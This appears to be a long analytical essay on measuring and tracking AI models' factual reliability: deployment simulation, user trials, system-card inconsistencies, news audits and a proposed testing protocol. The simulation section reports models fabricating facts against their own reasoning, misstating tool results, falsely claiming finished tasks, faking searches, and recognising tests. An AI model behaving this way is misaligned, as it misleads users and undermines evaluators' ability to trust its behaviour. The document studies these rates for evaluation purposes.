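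A random sample has to be large to measure error rates precisely in sensitive domains. If 2% of conversations concern medicine, a sample of 10,000 contains only about 200 medical conversations, and a measured error rate of 2% would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. The tester can draw more medical conversations and then weight the results to match their real share of use. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for rare failures.

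User reports cost less, but their number can rise while errors fall, as can the number of court cases with invented citations. Suppose a model gives 20,000 false answers in a million, and users notice 10% of them and report 5% of the ones they notice. The company receives 100 reports. If the next model makes half as many errors, but an easier report button triples the share of noticed errors that users report, the company receives 150.

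Reports are still a good way to discover new kinds of error. To turn them into an error rate, the company would have to check a random sample of answers and count how many of the false ones users had flagged. In the example, users flagged only one in 200 of the first model's false answers, so the company would need thousands of confirmed false answers to measure the reporting rate well.

### How deployment simulation works

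A sample of real conversations describes only a model that people already use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents a method for estimating how often a new model will misbehave before anyone outside the company has used it. OpenAI applied it to GPT‑5.6 Sol in four steps:

1. It drew past ChatGPT conversations with GPT‑5.5 at random, from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. It left out conversations with images or other media.
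2. It removed GPT‑5.5's last answer from each conversation and had GPT‑5.6 Sol write a new one. Everything before that answer stayed the same.
3. An automatic grader labelled the new answers for particular kinds of bad behaviour.
4. OpenAI put GPT‑5.5 through the same procedure and compared the two simulated rates.

If a tenant had asked GPT‑5.5 three questions about a lease, GPT‑5.6 Sol would receive all three questions and GPT‑5.5's first two replies, then write only the third reply.

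The share of bad answers in the simulation is the forecast for real use. For example, OpenAI estimated that 8.6 of every 100,000 answers from GPT‑5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy.

OpenAI also measured how realistic the simulation was. It had GPT‑5.5 rewrite answers in its own old conversations and compared the simulated rates with the real ones. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, which includes deceiving the user. With an error of a factor of 1.5, the simulation would estimate a true rate of 10 per 100,000 as either 15 or about 6.7. Comparing two simulations, as in the fourth step, cancels some of this error if the simulation distorts both models' behaviour in the same way.

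Forecasts can also be wrong because people's conversations change after a release. For earlier GPT‑5 models, OpenAI compared forecasts with what later happened in production. The median error was again 1.5, but some forecasts were much worse. The largest miss for GPT‑5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and found 35.2. OpenAI hasn't been able to check its GPT‑5.5 forecasts fairly because it has since changed the simulation too much.

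The method still predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven of the same 13 for difficult prompts. Models also rarely recognize the replayed conversations as tests, which matters if a model is more careful when it detects a test. When OpenAI asked GPT‑5.2 to identify tests, it labeled 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with nearly all of the conventional tests.

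This advantage may be shrinking. OpenAI simulated its own staff's coding work and found that in 9.6% of tasks, GPT‑6 Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test. The rate was 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done.

### What the simulation shows about false claims

The category closest to hallucination in these simulations is "fabricated facts", which Williams and colleagues define as presenting information as true when the model's written reasoning indicates that it isn't. This includes a model that cites a court case after noting in its reasoning that it couldn't find the case, but not a model that says paracetamol never affects warfarin because it wrongly believes this.

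Most hallucinations are probably honest mistakes of this kind. GPT‑5.2 fabricated facts in about 0.27% of its answers in production, while OpenAI's test on representative prompts found factual errors in 6.1%, more than 20 times that rate. The ratio is rough because the graders and settings differed, but a forecast of fabricated facts clearly leaves out most of the errors that the announced reductions cover.

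The table shows forecasts for GPT‑5.4 in four categories that concern honesty. The figures are cases per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT‑5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT‑5.4 | GPT‑5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Misstating or inventing the results of a tool, such as a search | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
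| Claiming to have finished a task without doing so | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |

The forecast that the rate of false reports about tools would triple was excellent, and a company needs to know about such a change before release. The forecast for fabricated facts was poor. It was less than half of GPT‑5.2's rate, but the real rate rose by a fifth. Assuming no change would have given a better estimate.

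OpenAI forecast that GPT‑5.6 Sol would produce 10% fewer cases of concealed uncertainty than GPT‑5.5 and about 30% fewer false claims of finished work. Both changes passed OpenAI's lenient test of statistical significance, which allowed a 10% chance of a false positive in each comparison and didn't correct for the number of comparisons. With 20 categories and no real changes, about two would appear significant by chance.

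The simulation apparently also predicted more fabricated facts, though OpenAI doesn't list this among the significant changes. The company writes that the rate is "very low" and that the grader for this category has "lower precision", meaning that a smaller share of the answers it flags really contain fabricated facts.

Low precision is a good reason to distrust the estimated rate, but a weaker reason to dismiss an increase in it. False alarms usually make relative changes in either direction look smaller than they are. They could create a false increase only if the new model's answers triggered more of them. To find out whether they did, OpenAI would have to check a sample of flagged answers from both models.

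### What a replayed conversation leaves out

The simulation ends with the new model's answer, so it can't show how the user would respond. Suppose a patient asks about ibuprofen and the new model's answer is a question about what other medicines they take. The question might prevent a serious error, or the patient might forget to mention that they take warfarin. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in early experiments, but they were forecasting the model's misbehaviour, not the user's decisions.

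People who trust a new model more may also ask it harder questions, such as how to contest a tax bill instead of when it is due. The error rate in real use could then stay the same even if the new model made fewer errors on every old question.

The old model's earlier replies can also distort the results. If GPT‑5.5 gave the wrong filing deadline in its first reply, the new model has to continue a conversation that already contains the mistake. It may repeat an error it wouldn't have made itself, or get credit for correcting one.

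Williams and colleagues' study of the GPT‑5 models left out some of the most important conversations in sensitive domains. It excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, products built on OpenAI's API, temporary chats and all conversations with attached files. The sample therefore wouldn't include a nurse's conversation on a hospital's Enterprise account or a tenant's conversation about an uploaded lease.

Very rare errors are out of reach too. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

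OpenAI could use the same method for ordinary false claims, which aren't among the 20 categories in its study. It would need a grader that checks facts, since a model's reasoning won't reveal a mistake the model hasn't detected. It would also have to account for changes in web search results, because a replayed question about this year's tax limits may bring up different pages from those the old model retrieved.

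Outside researchers could try this with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of the conversations, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, only modestly better than chance.

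### What people do with the answers

A model capable of giving the right answer can still fail to help the person using it. In a randomized trial published in 2026, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations. One participant, for example, had to imagine being a student with a sudden, very severe headache. Participants had to choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name conditions that might explain the symptoms. Some used GPT‑4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

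Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each of the ten situations, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers also gave the full descriptions directly to the models.

| | GPT‑4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
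| Participant names one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The control group did better than participants who used the models, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone were right about what to do 56.3% of the time on average. Participants who used them were right in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group.

The table shows that information was lost at two points. First, participants often left out symptoms when they described the case to the model. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never added more. Second, even when the model named a relevant condition, many participants didn't include it in their answer.

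Participants were also poor at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is barely better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

A better model might therefore help less than its test scores suggest. If the same proportion of successes were still lost in conversation, a model that named a relevant condition every time when tested alone would raise the participants' success rate only from about 34% to about 36%. That assumption is pessimistic, because a newer model might ask better questions or explain its suggestions more clearly.

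The trial took place between August and October 2024, so its models are far behind those of late 2026. The participants were also only imagining their symptoms, and a frightened person might describe a real headache more or less fully. But the basic problem may remain, since doctors in the trial by Wu and colleagues also left out appropriate recommendations that the much newer GPT‑5.4 had given them.

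Bean and colleagues tried two substitutes for human participants, and neither worked well. The models' scores on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users were right less than 20% of the time. Simulated patients, played by another language model, did better than real people, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and they didn't have trouble in the same situations.

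### Errors that nobody notices

Many professionals check a model's answers before using them. What matters for their clients and patients is the rate of errors that get past the check:

unnoticed error rate = error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

A better model can make this rate worse if people respond by checking less. All the inputs in this table are illustrative:

| | Error rate | Share caught | Unnoticed error rate |
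|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4% | 60% | 1.6% |
| New model, same checking | 2% | 60% | 0.8% |
| New model, less checking | 2% | 20% | 1.6% |
| New model, hardly any checking | 2% | 10% | 1.8% |

The model's error rate halves, but if the share caught drops from 60% to 10%, slightly more errors get through than before.

If the error rate falls by half, less checking can cancel the gain only for people who were catching more than half of the old errors. Someone who never checked gets the full benefit of the better model. The danger is greatest for careful users. A law firm that caught 95% of errors at a 4% error rate would miss errors in 0.2% of outputs. If it relaxed and caught only 85% at a 2% error rate, it would miss errors in 0.3%.

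The share of errors that people catch can also fall even if they check just as carefully, because the remaining errors may be harder to spot. For example, a new model might stop inventing court cases but still cite real ones that don't support its argument.

The trial by Bean and colleagues can't show whether people check answers less as models improve, because they didn't vary the accuracy of each model. Their participants judged answers in different ways. One explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident", while another held back information to test the model's suggestions.

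Research on a different task gives some reason to worry that people checking AI output will miss more errors when errors are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for tools in an artificial version of baggage screening. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in 100 did. Checking a legal memo is a very different task, but it also involves looking for something that is usually absent.

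Researchers could test whether professionals check less carefully when errors are rarer by giving similar groups the same documents with different numbers of planted errors and measuring the share each group catches. If lawyers caught 60% of errors when 4% of claims were false and still caught about 60% when 2% were, there would be much less reason to worry about this.

### Average accuracy and reliability

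Two models with the same average error rate can differ greatly in how safe they are to rely on. One may be less consistent, meaning that its answers change more often when someone repeats or rewords a question. A simple measure of consistency is the share of questions a model gets right in all of, say, five attempts.

Suppose model X always gets 90 of 100 questions right and the other 10 wrong, while model Y has a 90% chance of getting each question right every time it is asked. Both are 90% accurate. If each question is asked five times, X gets 90 questions right all five times, but Y does so for only about 59. X is more consistent, but its errors are harder to find because asking again gives the same wrong answer. A high consistency score is therefore reassuring only if accuracy is also high.

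OpenAI already uses an all-or-nothing measure for attempts to break its models' safety rules. In one test described in the GPT‑6 Astra system card, the model passed only if it withstood every attempt in a series. OpenAI describes no such measure in the card's section on hallucinations.

Bean and colleagues give an extreme example of inconsistency, in which two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to seek emergency care. Much of this variation disappeared in conversations with simulated patients. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and situation, the simulated patient chose the right course of action in either all ten runs or none. Repeated tests with simulated users can therefore make a product look more consistent than it is.

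Errors may also be concentrated in certain topics, languages or groups of patients. If a model errs on 1% of questions in English and 21% of questions in other languages, and 95% of questions are in English, its average error rate is 2%. In a clinic where half of the questions are in other languages, the rate would be 11%. Reporting an error rate for every group would show these differences, provided each group has enough cases. If a model made no errors on 50 questions in Polish, its true error rate in Polish could still plausibly be as high as about 6%.

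In the November results from Vals AI, errors were concentrated in certain topics. GPT‑5.6 Sol passed most of the health law questions but few of the family law ones.

The remaining difference is calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. A common measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. For example, a model might get 70 of 100 answers right at 90% confidence and 55 of 100 right at 60% confidence. The gaps are 20 and 5 points, so the calibration error is 12.5 points.

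The negative scores in Kalai, Nachum and colleagues' 2026 experiment with confidence thresholds mean that the share of right answers among those the models chose to give was below the stated threshold. So when the four models answered a question that called for 90% confidence, users couldn't count on the answer being right nine times out of ten.

The forecast of 10% fewer cases of concealed uncertainty for GPT‑5.6 Sol is encouraging, but it doesn't measure calibration. A model's answers can disclose its uncertainty and still be overconfident or underconfident.

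### Before an organization relaxes its checks

A hospital that reads about a 50% reduction in errors may want its staff to spend less time checking. Suppose it produces 10,000 AI-written summaries a month, each with at most one error, and staff catch 80% of the errors in the summaries they check. With the old model, 4% of the summaries (400) had an error, and staff checked them all, so 80 errors got through each month. The new model makes 200 errors a month. If the hospital is still willing to let 80 through, staff can skip a quarter of the summaries, chosen at random. On average, they would then miss 30 of the 150 errors in the summaries they check, plus the 50 in the summaries they skip.

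The hospital could skip checking only a quarter of the summaries, if it chose them at random. Checking the other 75% would catch 120 of the 200 errors and let 80 through. If the hospital instead halved its checks because the number of errors had halved, 120 errors would get through.

The hospital can do much better if it knows where the errors are. Suppose 80% of them occur in the 30% of summaries with long medication lists. Checking all of those and no others would catch 128 errors and miss 72. The hospital would do less than a third of the original work, and fewer errors would get through than before. But it needs its own data to find such a pattern, and it has to keep checking some of the other summaries in case the pattern changes.

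An announced percentage provides almost none of the inputs to this calculation. The hospital needs the error rate on its own documents, with its own settings, and separate rates for groups such as children and patients who need an interpreter. It also needs separate counts of dangerous errors and omissions. Finally, it needs to know how many errors its staff catch, which it can measure by planting some in test documents.

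A law firm would need results for its own areas of law and its own courts, including how often a cited case supports the sentence it follows. If its lawyers will check only the answers that the model marks as uncertain, the firm also needs to know how many errors appear in the answers marked as certain. For example, if the model marks 20% of its answers as uncertain and these contain half of the errors, the lawyers will miss at least half of the errors.

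For a bank, consistency may matter as much as the average error rate. Two customers with the same income and debts should get the same answer about a loan even if they word the question differently. The bank can test this by writing several versions of each question, running each version repeatedly, and having staff check the answers that vary and a sample of those that don't.

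## How to track factual reliability over time

Suppose ChatGPT gets 10% of a set of legal questions wrong in January and 9% in April. The model may have improved, but other changes could also have affected the error rate. OpenAI may have changed the model's hidden instructions, and web searches may have returned different pages. If the tester drew new questions for April, they may have been easier. If the grader changed, the new one may be stricter or more lenient. The law may also have changed, so that an answer that was right in January is wrong in April.

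These changes can hide one another. The model could have improved a lot while a stricter grader hid most of the gain, or it could have stayed the same while the questions got easier. Testers have little time to sort this out because models change often. OpenAI added test results for GPT‑6 Luna to the GPT‑6 Astra card on 22 September 2026. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, the front page of the site where the company publishes its cards, lists two updates covering Luna in October.

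### Changes that users discover for themselves

In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which drew wide attention to changes in reliability between versions of a model. They put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT‑4. Accuracy in judging whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of the model's programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%.

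Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that the paper had mistaken a change in behaviour for a loss of ability. Every number in the first version of the test was prime. By their account, the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "not prime", so accuracy collapsed because the default guess had changed. Similarly, the June model put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running as delivered even when the code was fine.

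The criticism was right about the size of the drop, but perhaps too dismissive. Chen and colleagues later added numbers that weren't prime, and accuracy still fell, from 84% in March to 51% in June. A model that always gives the same answer would get about half of such a test right, so the June model did no better than that, while the March model apparently had some real skill.

A change in a model's behaviour matters for tracking errors even if its ability is intact. A company whose software ran GPT‑4's code automatically had a broken product in June. Changes in behaviour and losses of ability need different remedies, since a line of instructions can remove formatting marks but can't supply missing knowledge.

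A product can change even when the model's name and training don't. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin compared Meta's open Llama models with the versions that commercial providers offered under the same names. In 11 of 31 cases, the provider's outputs differed detectably from those of Meta's original. The test needs only a small number of answers per prompt, but it doesn't measure whether the provider's version is worse.

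Bugs in the systems that run a model can also make its answers worse. In September 2025, Anthropic described three such bugs that had affected Claude over the previous weeks. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, affecting 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Users complained before the company's own tests picked up the problem. Testing the model at release could not have found these bugs, because they appeared later.

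### Where OpenAI's series breaks

OpenAI has published hallucination results in many of its system cards since GPT‑5, but they don't form a continuous series.

| Card | Test conversations | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5, August 2025 | Representative of ChatGPT use | False claims; answers with a major error |
| GPT‑5.2, December 2025 | Representative of ChatGPT use | False claims; answers with a major error |
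| GPT‑5.5, April 2026 | User-flagged | False claims; answers with an error |
| GPT‑5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Factuality-heavy, user-flagged and high-stakes | False claims; answers with any error |
| GPT‑5.6, July 2026 | User-flagged | Answers with any error; repeats of the flagged error |
| GPT‑5.6 update, August 2026 | Factuality-heavy, user-flagged and high-stakes | False claims; answers with any error |
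| GPT‑6 Astra, September 2026 | User-flagged | Answers with any error; repeats of the flagged error |

The two broader sets disappeared in July and came back in August, so coverage hasn't declined steadily since May. OpenAI seems to use one group of tests for updates to everyday ChatGPT and another for its flagship models. In October, OpenAI's card for the GPT‑6 Sol and Luna update and its addendum on GPT‑6.1 Terra each listed user-flagged cases as the only hallucination test, so neither gave a separate hallucination result for medicine, law or finance.

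OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) covers two more models, GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol. To compare them with GPT‑5 through the earlier cards, a reader would have to switch from results on flagged conversations to results on representative ones, and no card in the table reports both.

Two cards can report different results for the same model even when they use the same kind of test. The August 2025 card gave two error rates for GPT‑5 Thinking, and OpenAI tested the model again for its December card. AIgazine, which published Lyubimova's summary of that card, gives the December figures.

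| GPT‑5 Thinking | August 2025 card | December 2025 card |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| Answers with a major error | 4.8% | 7.3% |

One rate fell by three-quarters and the other rose by half. If GPT‑5 had simply got better or worse, we would expect both to move in the same direction, so the test probably changed. For example, a grader that split answers into smaller claims would find a lower share of false claims, and a broader definition of "major" would raise the other rate. OpenAI also ran the December test at the highest reasoning effort, which may have made the answers longer.

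Comparing error rates from different system cards can be misleading. GPT‑5.2 Thinking had an error in 5.8% of its answers, which is 21% lower than GPT‑5's rate in the same December card but 21% higher than GPT‑5's rate in the August card. For false claims, the reduction is 27% within the December card but would appear to be 82% if the August figure were used for GPT‑5.

OpenAI's warnings about such comparisons have become stronger. In May, it wrote only that values for older models "may vary slightly" from those at launch. In July, it added that scores from different cards are generally not comparable, and it repeated this in August and September. The warning always appears in the section on disallowed or unsafe content, but the GPT‑5 figures suggest that it applies to hallucination scores too.

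Secondhand reports add further confusion about what is being counted. *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (van Weelie, 2026) opens by saying that the new Sol makes about 68% fewer factual errors, and only later explains correctly that the figure refers to answers with at least one error. A timeline built from such openings would mix counts of false claims with counts of answers that contain them.

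Anthropic handled a similar break better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online digest of the company's card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of whether models go along with false premises. Anthropic had made the test harder, so the results weren't comparable with those in earlier cards. But it ran five models on the new version, so Mythos Preview's honesty rate of 80.0% can be compared with 76.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.6.

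### HealthBench and the corrected scores

OpenAI's cards come closest to an unbroken series with HealthBench Professional, the test based on clinicians' questions. The July card gives length-adjusted scores for GPT‑5 and most of its successors, and the September card adds GPT‑6 Astra.

| GPT‑5 | GPT‑5.1 | GPT‑5.2 | GPT‑5.4 | GPT‑5.5 | GPT‑5.6 Sol | GPT‑6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.2 | 39.6 | 45.9 | 48.1 | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

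HealthBench Professional doesn't measure hallucination, but the table shows how a long series can reveal a decline between model versions. GPT‑5.1 scored lower than GPT‑5, and GPT‑5.2 only returned to GPT‑5's level. The penalty for long answers accounts for about half of the drop. GPT‑5.1 also did worse than GPT‑5 on OpenAI's factual test.

GPT‑5.6 Sol has exactly the same score and average answer length (3,228 characters) in July and September, so OpenAI evidently copied the July results into the new card instead of running the model again. This avoids a rerun and keeps the published figures consistent, but it makes the comparison with Astra risky, because any change in the test set-up between July and September would affect only Astra's score.

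On 22 September, 19 days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench values to correct a "misconfiguration". The change log doesn't give the old values, so it doesn't show how large the error was or whether it had inflated Astra's scores. If OpenAI had rerun GPT‑5.6 Sol alongside Astra, an unexpected change in Sol's score might have exposed the problem before publication.

Adding the same number of points to every model's score is not a safe way to correct for a change in the test. On the main HealthBench test, GPT‑5.3 Instant scored 1.3 points lower than GPT‑5.2 Instant in the March card. In May, after OpenAI updated its implementation of the test, the unadjusted gap between the two models was 3.6 points.

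### A rate that changed within hours

Even a single published figure can change, as the announcement of GPT‑6 Astra shows. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the web page from 3 and 4 September.

| Version of the page | GPT‑5.6 Sol | GPT‑6 Astra | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon of 3 September | 12.2% | 4.2% | 66% | 8.0 points |
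| 5:20 p.m. on 3 September | 9.4% | 2.0% | 79% | 7.4 points |
| 4 September | 12.2% | 4.2% | 66% | 8.0 points |

Both hallucination rates fell by two to three points and then rose again. The relative reduction grew for a while, even though the absolute reduction shrank.

OpenAI told Forlini that most tests have noise of "a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the surrounding software and the run. That much noise is reasonable for a score of 60%, but it could be half or more of an error rate of 4.2%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained in the same article that the system card doesn't give the number of test items. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a data and evaluation company, found late changes unsurprising but wanted companies to say what had changed whenever they revise a score.

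OpenAI once planned something closer to continuous tracking. In May 2025 it opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page comparing its models' results on several tests, including two for hallucination. System cards described models at launch, and the hub was meant to keep the results up to date afterwards. OpenAI now publishes its cards on the newer Deployment Safety Hub, for which it describes a similar aim, but the front page lists documents by release and has no running chart of scores. It isn't clear whether OpenAI formally closed the older hub.

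### Two news audits

Outside groups have repeated their audits of how chatbots handle news. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asks ten leading chatbots about ten false claims circulating online. It asks about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as someone who assumes the claim is true, and as someone who wants to spread it. Each round therefore produces 300 answers.

| Share of answers | August 2024 | August 2025 |
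|---|---|---|
| Repeat the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Correct the false claim | 51% | 65% |
| Decline to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Repeat the claim, among answers given | 26% | 35% |

The share of responses with a false claim nearly doubled, but the share of correct responses also rose because the chatbots had stopped declining questions. In 2024, they repeated the false claim in 26% of the questions they answered, or 18% of all questions. If they had answered every question and repeated the claim at the same rate, the overall rate would have been 26%. Answering more often could therefore explain about half of the increase. The other half arose either because the chatbots became less reliable or because the questions they used to decline were harder than average.

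NewsGuard tests new false claims as the news changes, so the 2025 claims may also have been more convincing. Ten claims is also a small sample. If all 300 answers were independent, the margin of error on the 17-point rise would be about 7 points. If answers about the same claim had a modest correlation of 0.2, the margin would be about 18 points, and the whole rise could be due to chance.

In December 2024, the BBC tested four assistants (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity) on 100 questions about the news, and its journalists found significant problems in 51% of the answers. In mid-2025 it repeated the exercise with the European Broadcasting Union and broadcasters from 18 countries. Among the answers that the BBC judged, the rate fell from 51% to 37%. The combined rate for all the broadcasters was 45%, but comparing it with the earlier 51% would be misleading because most of the new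 graders worked for other broadcasters and in other languages.

Refusals played little part in this, since they fell only from about 3% to 0.5%. But the questions had changed with the news, and "significant problems" includes poor sourcing and missing context as well as false statements. Across all the broadcasters, 20% of answers had major accuracy problems.

The two audits cover overlapping periods but show opposite trends. They may both be right, because NewsGuard tests how chatbots respond to planted falsehoods, while the BBC mostly asked ordinary questions. A tracker that used only one kind of question would have missed one of these trends.

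### A protocol for repeated measurement

Either a company or an outside group could use the following protocol, with a round every three months.

The tester starts with a fixed, secret set of questions. Experts write several hundred for each domain, some hard and some ordinary. Because the questions stay the same, they can't be the cause of a change in the score. For each answer, the tester records the date, the exact version of the model if known, the reasoning effort, the search setting and the type of account.

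A fixed set of questions gradually stops resembling what people ask, so each round also includes a random sample of current questions. A company can draw these from real conversations, and an outside group can ask volunteers to donate theirs.

The old and new models then answer both sets of questions during the same few days, under the same settings. The tester keeps every answer, along with the web pages the model retrieved. If the grader has changed since the last round, the new grader also judges the old answers again. This makes it possible to separate the changes, as in this invented example with the fixed set:

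| Model | Answers written in | Grader | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | January | January version | 10% |
| Old | January | April version | 11% |
| Old | April | April version | 12% |
| New | April | April version | 9% |

The measured error rate falls from 10% in January to 9% in April, a relative reduction of 10%. But the new grader is stricter, which adds one percentage point, and changed conditions, such as worse search results, add another. With April's grader and conditions, the old model's error rate is 12%, so the new model's 9% is a relative reduction of 25%. Testing the old model on the fresh questions also shows whether users have started asking harder ones.

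The tester needs to check the grader in every round, even if the grader hasn't changed, because a new model may make errors that are harder to catch. Experts judge a random sample of each model's answers without knowing the grader's verdict, and the tester uses the results to correct the error rates. The sample should also include some answers that the experts judged in earlier rounds. If they now reject answers they once accepted, and the facts haven't changed, the experts' standards have drifted.

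Each question also needs an answer key with dates. In the 2025 news audit, some assistants still named Francis as pope weeks after the election of Leo XIV. "Francis" was correct in March 2025 but wrong by June, so the key should give the period for which each answer holds. The grader should use the entry for the date on which the model answered, even if the question is a repeat from an earlier test. Marking the questions that depend on changing facts also helps, because if errors rise only on those, the model's knowledge or its search results are probably out of date.

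In every round, the tester publishes the number of right, wrong and declined answers separately for medicine, law and finance, and distinguishes dangerous errors from minor ones.

Finally, the tester decides before the first round what result will count as an alarm. Otherwise, the tester can too easily dismiss a rise in the error rate as noise, or rerun the test until the rate looks better.

### An example with sample sizes

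Suppose a consumer group has 500 fixed questions each in medicine, law and finance, and the reference model gets 10% of them wrong. Because models' answers vary from run to run, the group expects two equally good models to receive different verdicts on 8% of the questions, with each model right on half of those.

If the current model gives at least 10 more wrong answers than the reference model on the original 500 questions in any domain, a rise of 2 percentage points, the group tests both models on 1,000 reserve questions from that domain. It raises the alarm publicly only if the current model also gives at least 20 more wrong answers on the reserve questions. These have to be new because a chance result that depends on the original questions could recur if the group reused them.

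| True change in the error rate | Chance of a first alarm | Chance of a confirmed alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 0.1% |
| 10% to 12% | 53% | 28% |
| 10% to 14% | 93% | 91% |

With three domains and four rounds, the group makes 12 comparisons a year. If nothing changes, the chance of at least one first-stage alarm during the year is roughly 50%, but the chance of a false public alarm is only about 1%. The second stage makes the group only slightly less likely to detect a rise of 4 points.

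The rule usually misses a rise of 2 points. The group would need about 1,400 questions per domain to catch a rise of that size 80% of the time in a single stage, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Whether that is worth doing depends on how serious the errors are. Two extra wrong answers in every 100 may be tolerable for the names of tax forms, but not for drug doses.

A slow rise in errors is easier to detect if the group compares every round with the same reference model instead of with the previous quarter. If errors rise by 1 point each quarter, the total rise from a fixed reference reaches 4 points after a year, and the group will almost certainly notice. Comparisons with the previous quarter would show only a 1-point rise each time, so the group would probably never confirm an alarm.

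Dangerous errors are too rare for this kind of rule. Instead, an expert could review each one, and if two in the same round are on the same topic, evaluators could ask the model a few hundred extra questions about that topic.

A quarterly round would also miss a fault that lasts three weeks, such as the ones at Anthropic. The group could send the product 50 fixed prompts every day and look for a clear change in the answers, as Gao and colleagues did with Llama. Such a change would be a good reason to run the full test early, though it wouldn't show that the product had become worse.

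### Cost and privacy

Experts' time is the main expense. With 1,500 fixed and 1,500 fresh questions, two models write 6,000 answers per round. If experts check 600 of them at 15 minutes each, that takes 150 hours, or $22,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. Four rounds a year would cost $90,000, not counting any reserve questions. A large AI company could afford this, but a consumer group would need a sponsor. Running the old model only on the fixed questions would save some money, but the group could no longer tell whether the fresh questions had become harder.

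The fresh sample also raises a privacy problem, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts. Removing names isn't always enough, because a rare disease and a small town can together identify someone. The tester could rewrite the details, but a different age or medicine can change the correct answer. It is safer for the company to keep the conversations and let outside experts judge them on its premises. The sample would still include only conversations from people who allow the company to use their data, and they may ask different questions from everyone else.

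### Leaked questions and retired models

An outside group must send its secret questions to the company that runs a product in order to test it. The company might then train on them, perhaps without meaning to. Opting out of training helps, but the group can't verify that the company complies.

The fresh sample helps show whether gains on the fixed set carry over to new questions. If errors on the fixed set fall from 10% to 6% while errors on fresh questions fall only from 10% to 9%, the fixed questions have probably leaked, or the company has tuned its model to similar ones. OpenAI takes a similar precaution in its jailbreak test for GPT‑6 Astra, where half of the prompts come from an attacker model that it didn't use to produce training data.

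Fixed questions become less useful over time even if they stay secret. OpenAI wrote in July that HealthBench, then a little over a year old, was approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models, and recommended the Professional version instead. From GPT‑5.5 to GPT‑6 Astra, the score rose by 1.8 points on the original test, compared with 12.9 on the Professional one. The tester could replace a fifth of the fixed questions each year and run both the questions being removed and their replacements in one round, to measure how much of a later change in the score comes from the replacement.

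The hardest practical problem is that companies withdraw old models. GPT‑5.5 Instant was ChatGPT's default for 93 days before OpenAI replaced it in August, so a quarterly test would have included it only once or twice. After that, the testing group could regrade its stored answers but couldn't test the old model on new questions or with new search results.

The group can partly solve this by comparing each model with the next while both are available, first A with B, then B with C, always on the same fixed questions. But the uncertainty grows with each comparison. If each has a margin of error of 2.5 points and the errors are independent, a chain of four comparisons has a margin of about 5 points.

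An open model that the group has downloaded makes a useful control, because nobody can change or withdraw it. If its error rate jumps between rounds under the same settings, the cause must be the questions, the search results, the grader or the facts. The size of that jump can't be used to correct ChatGPT's score exactly, since a stricter grader or worse search results may affect the two models differently. Companies could provide a better control by keeping each former default model available to testers for a year or two after removing it from the product.
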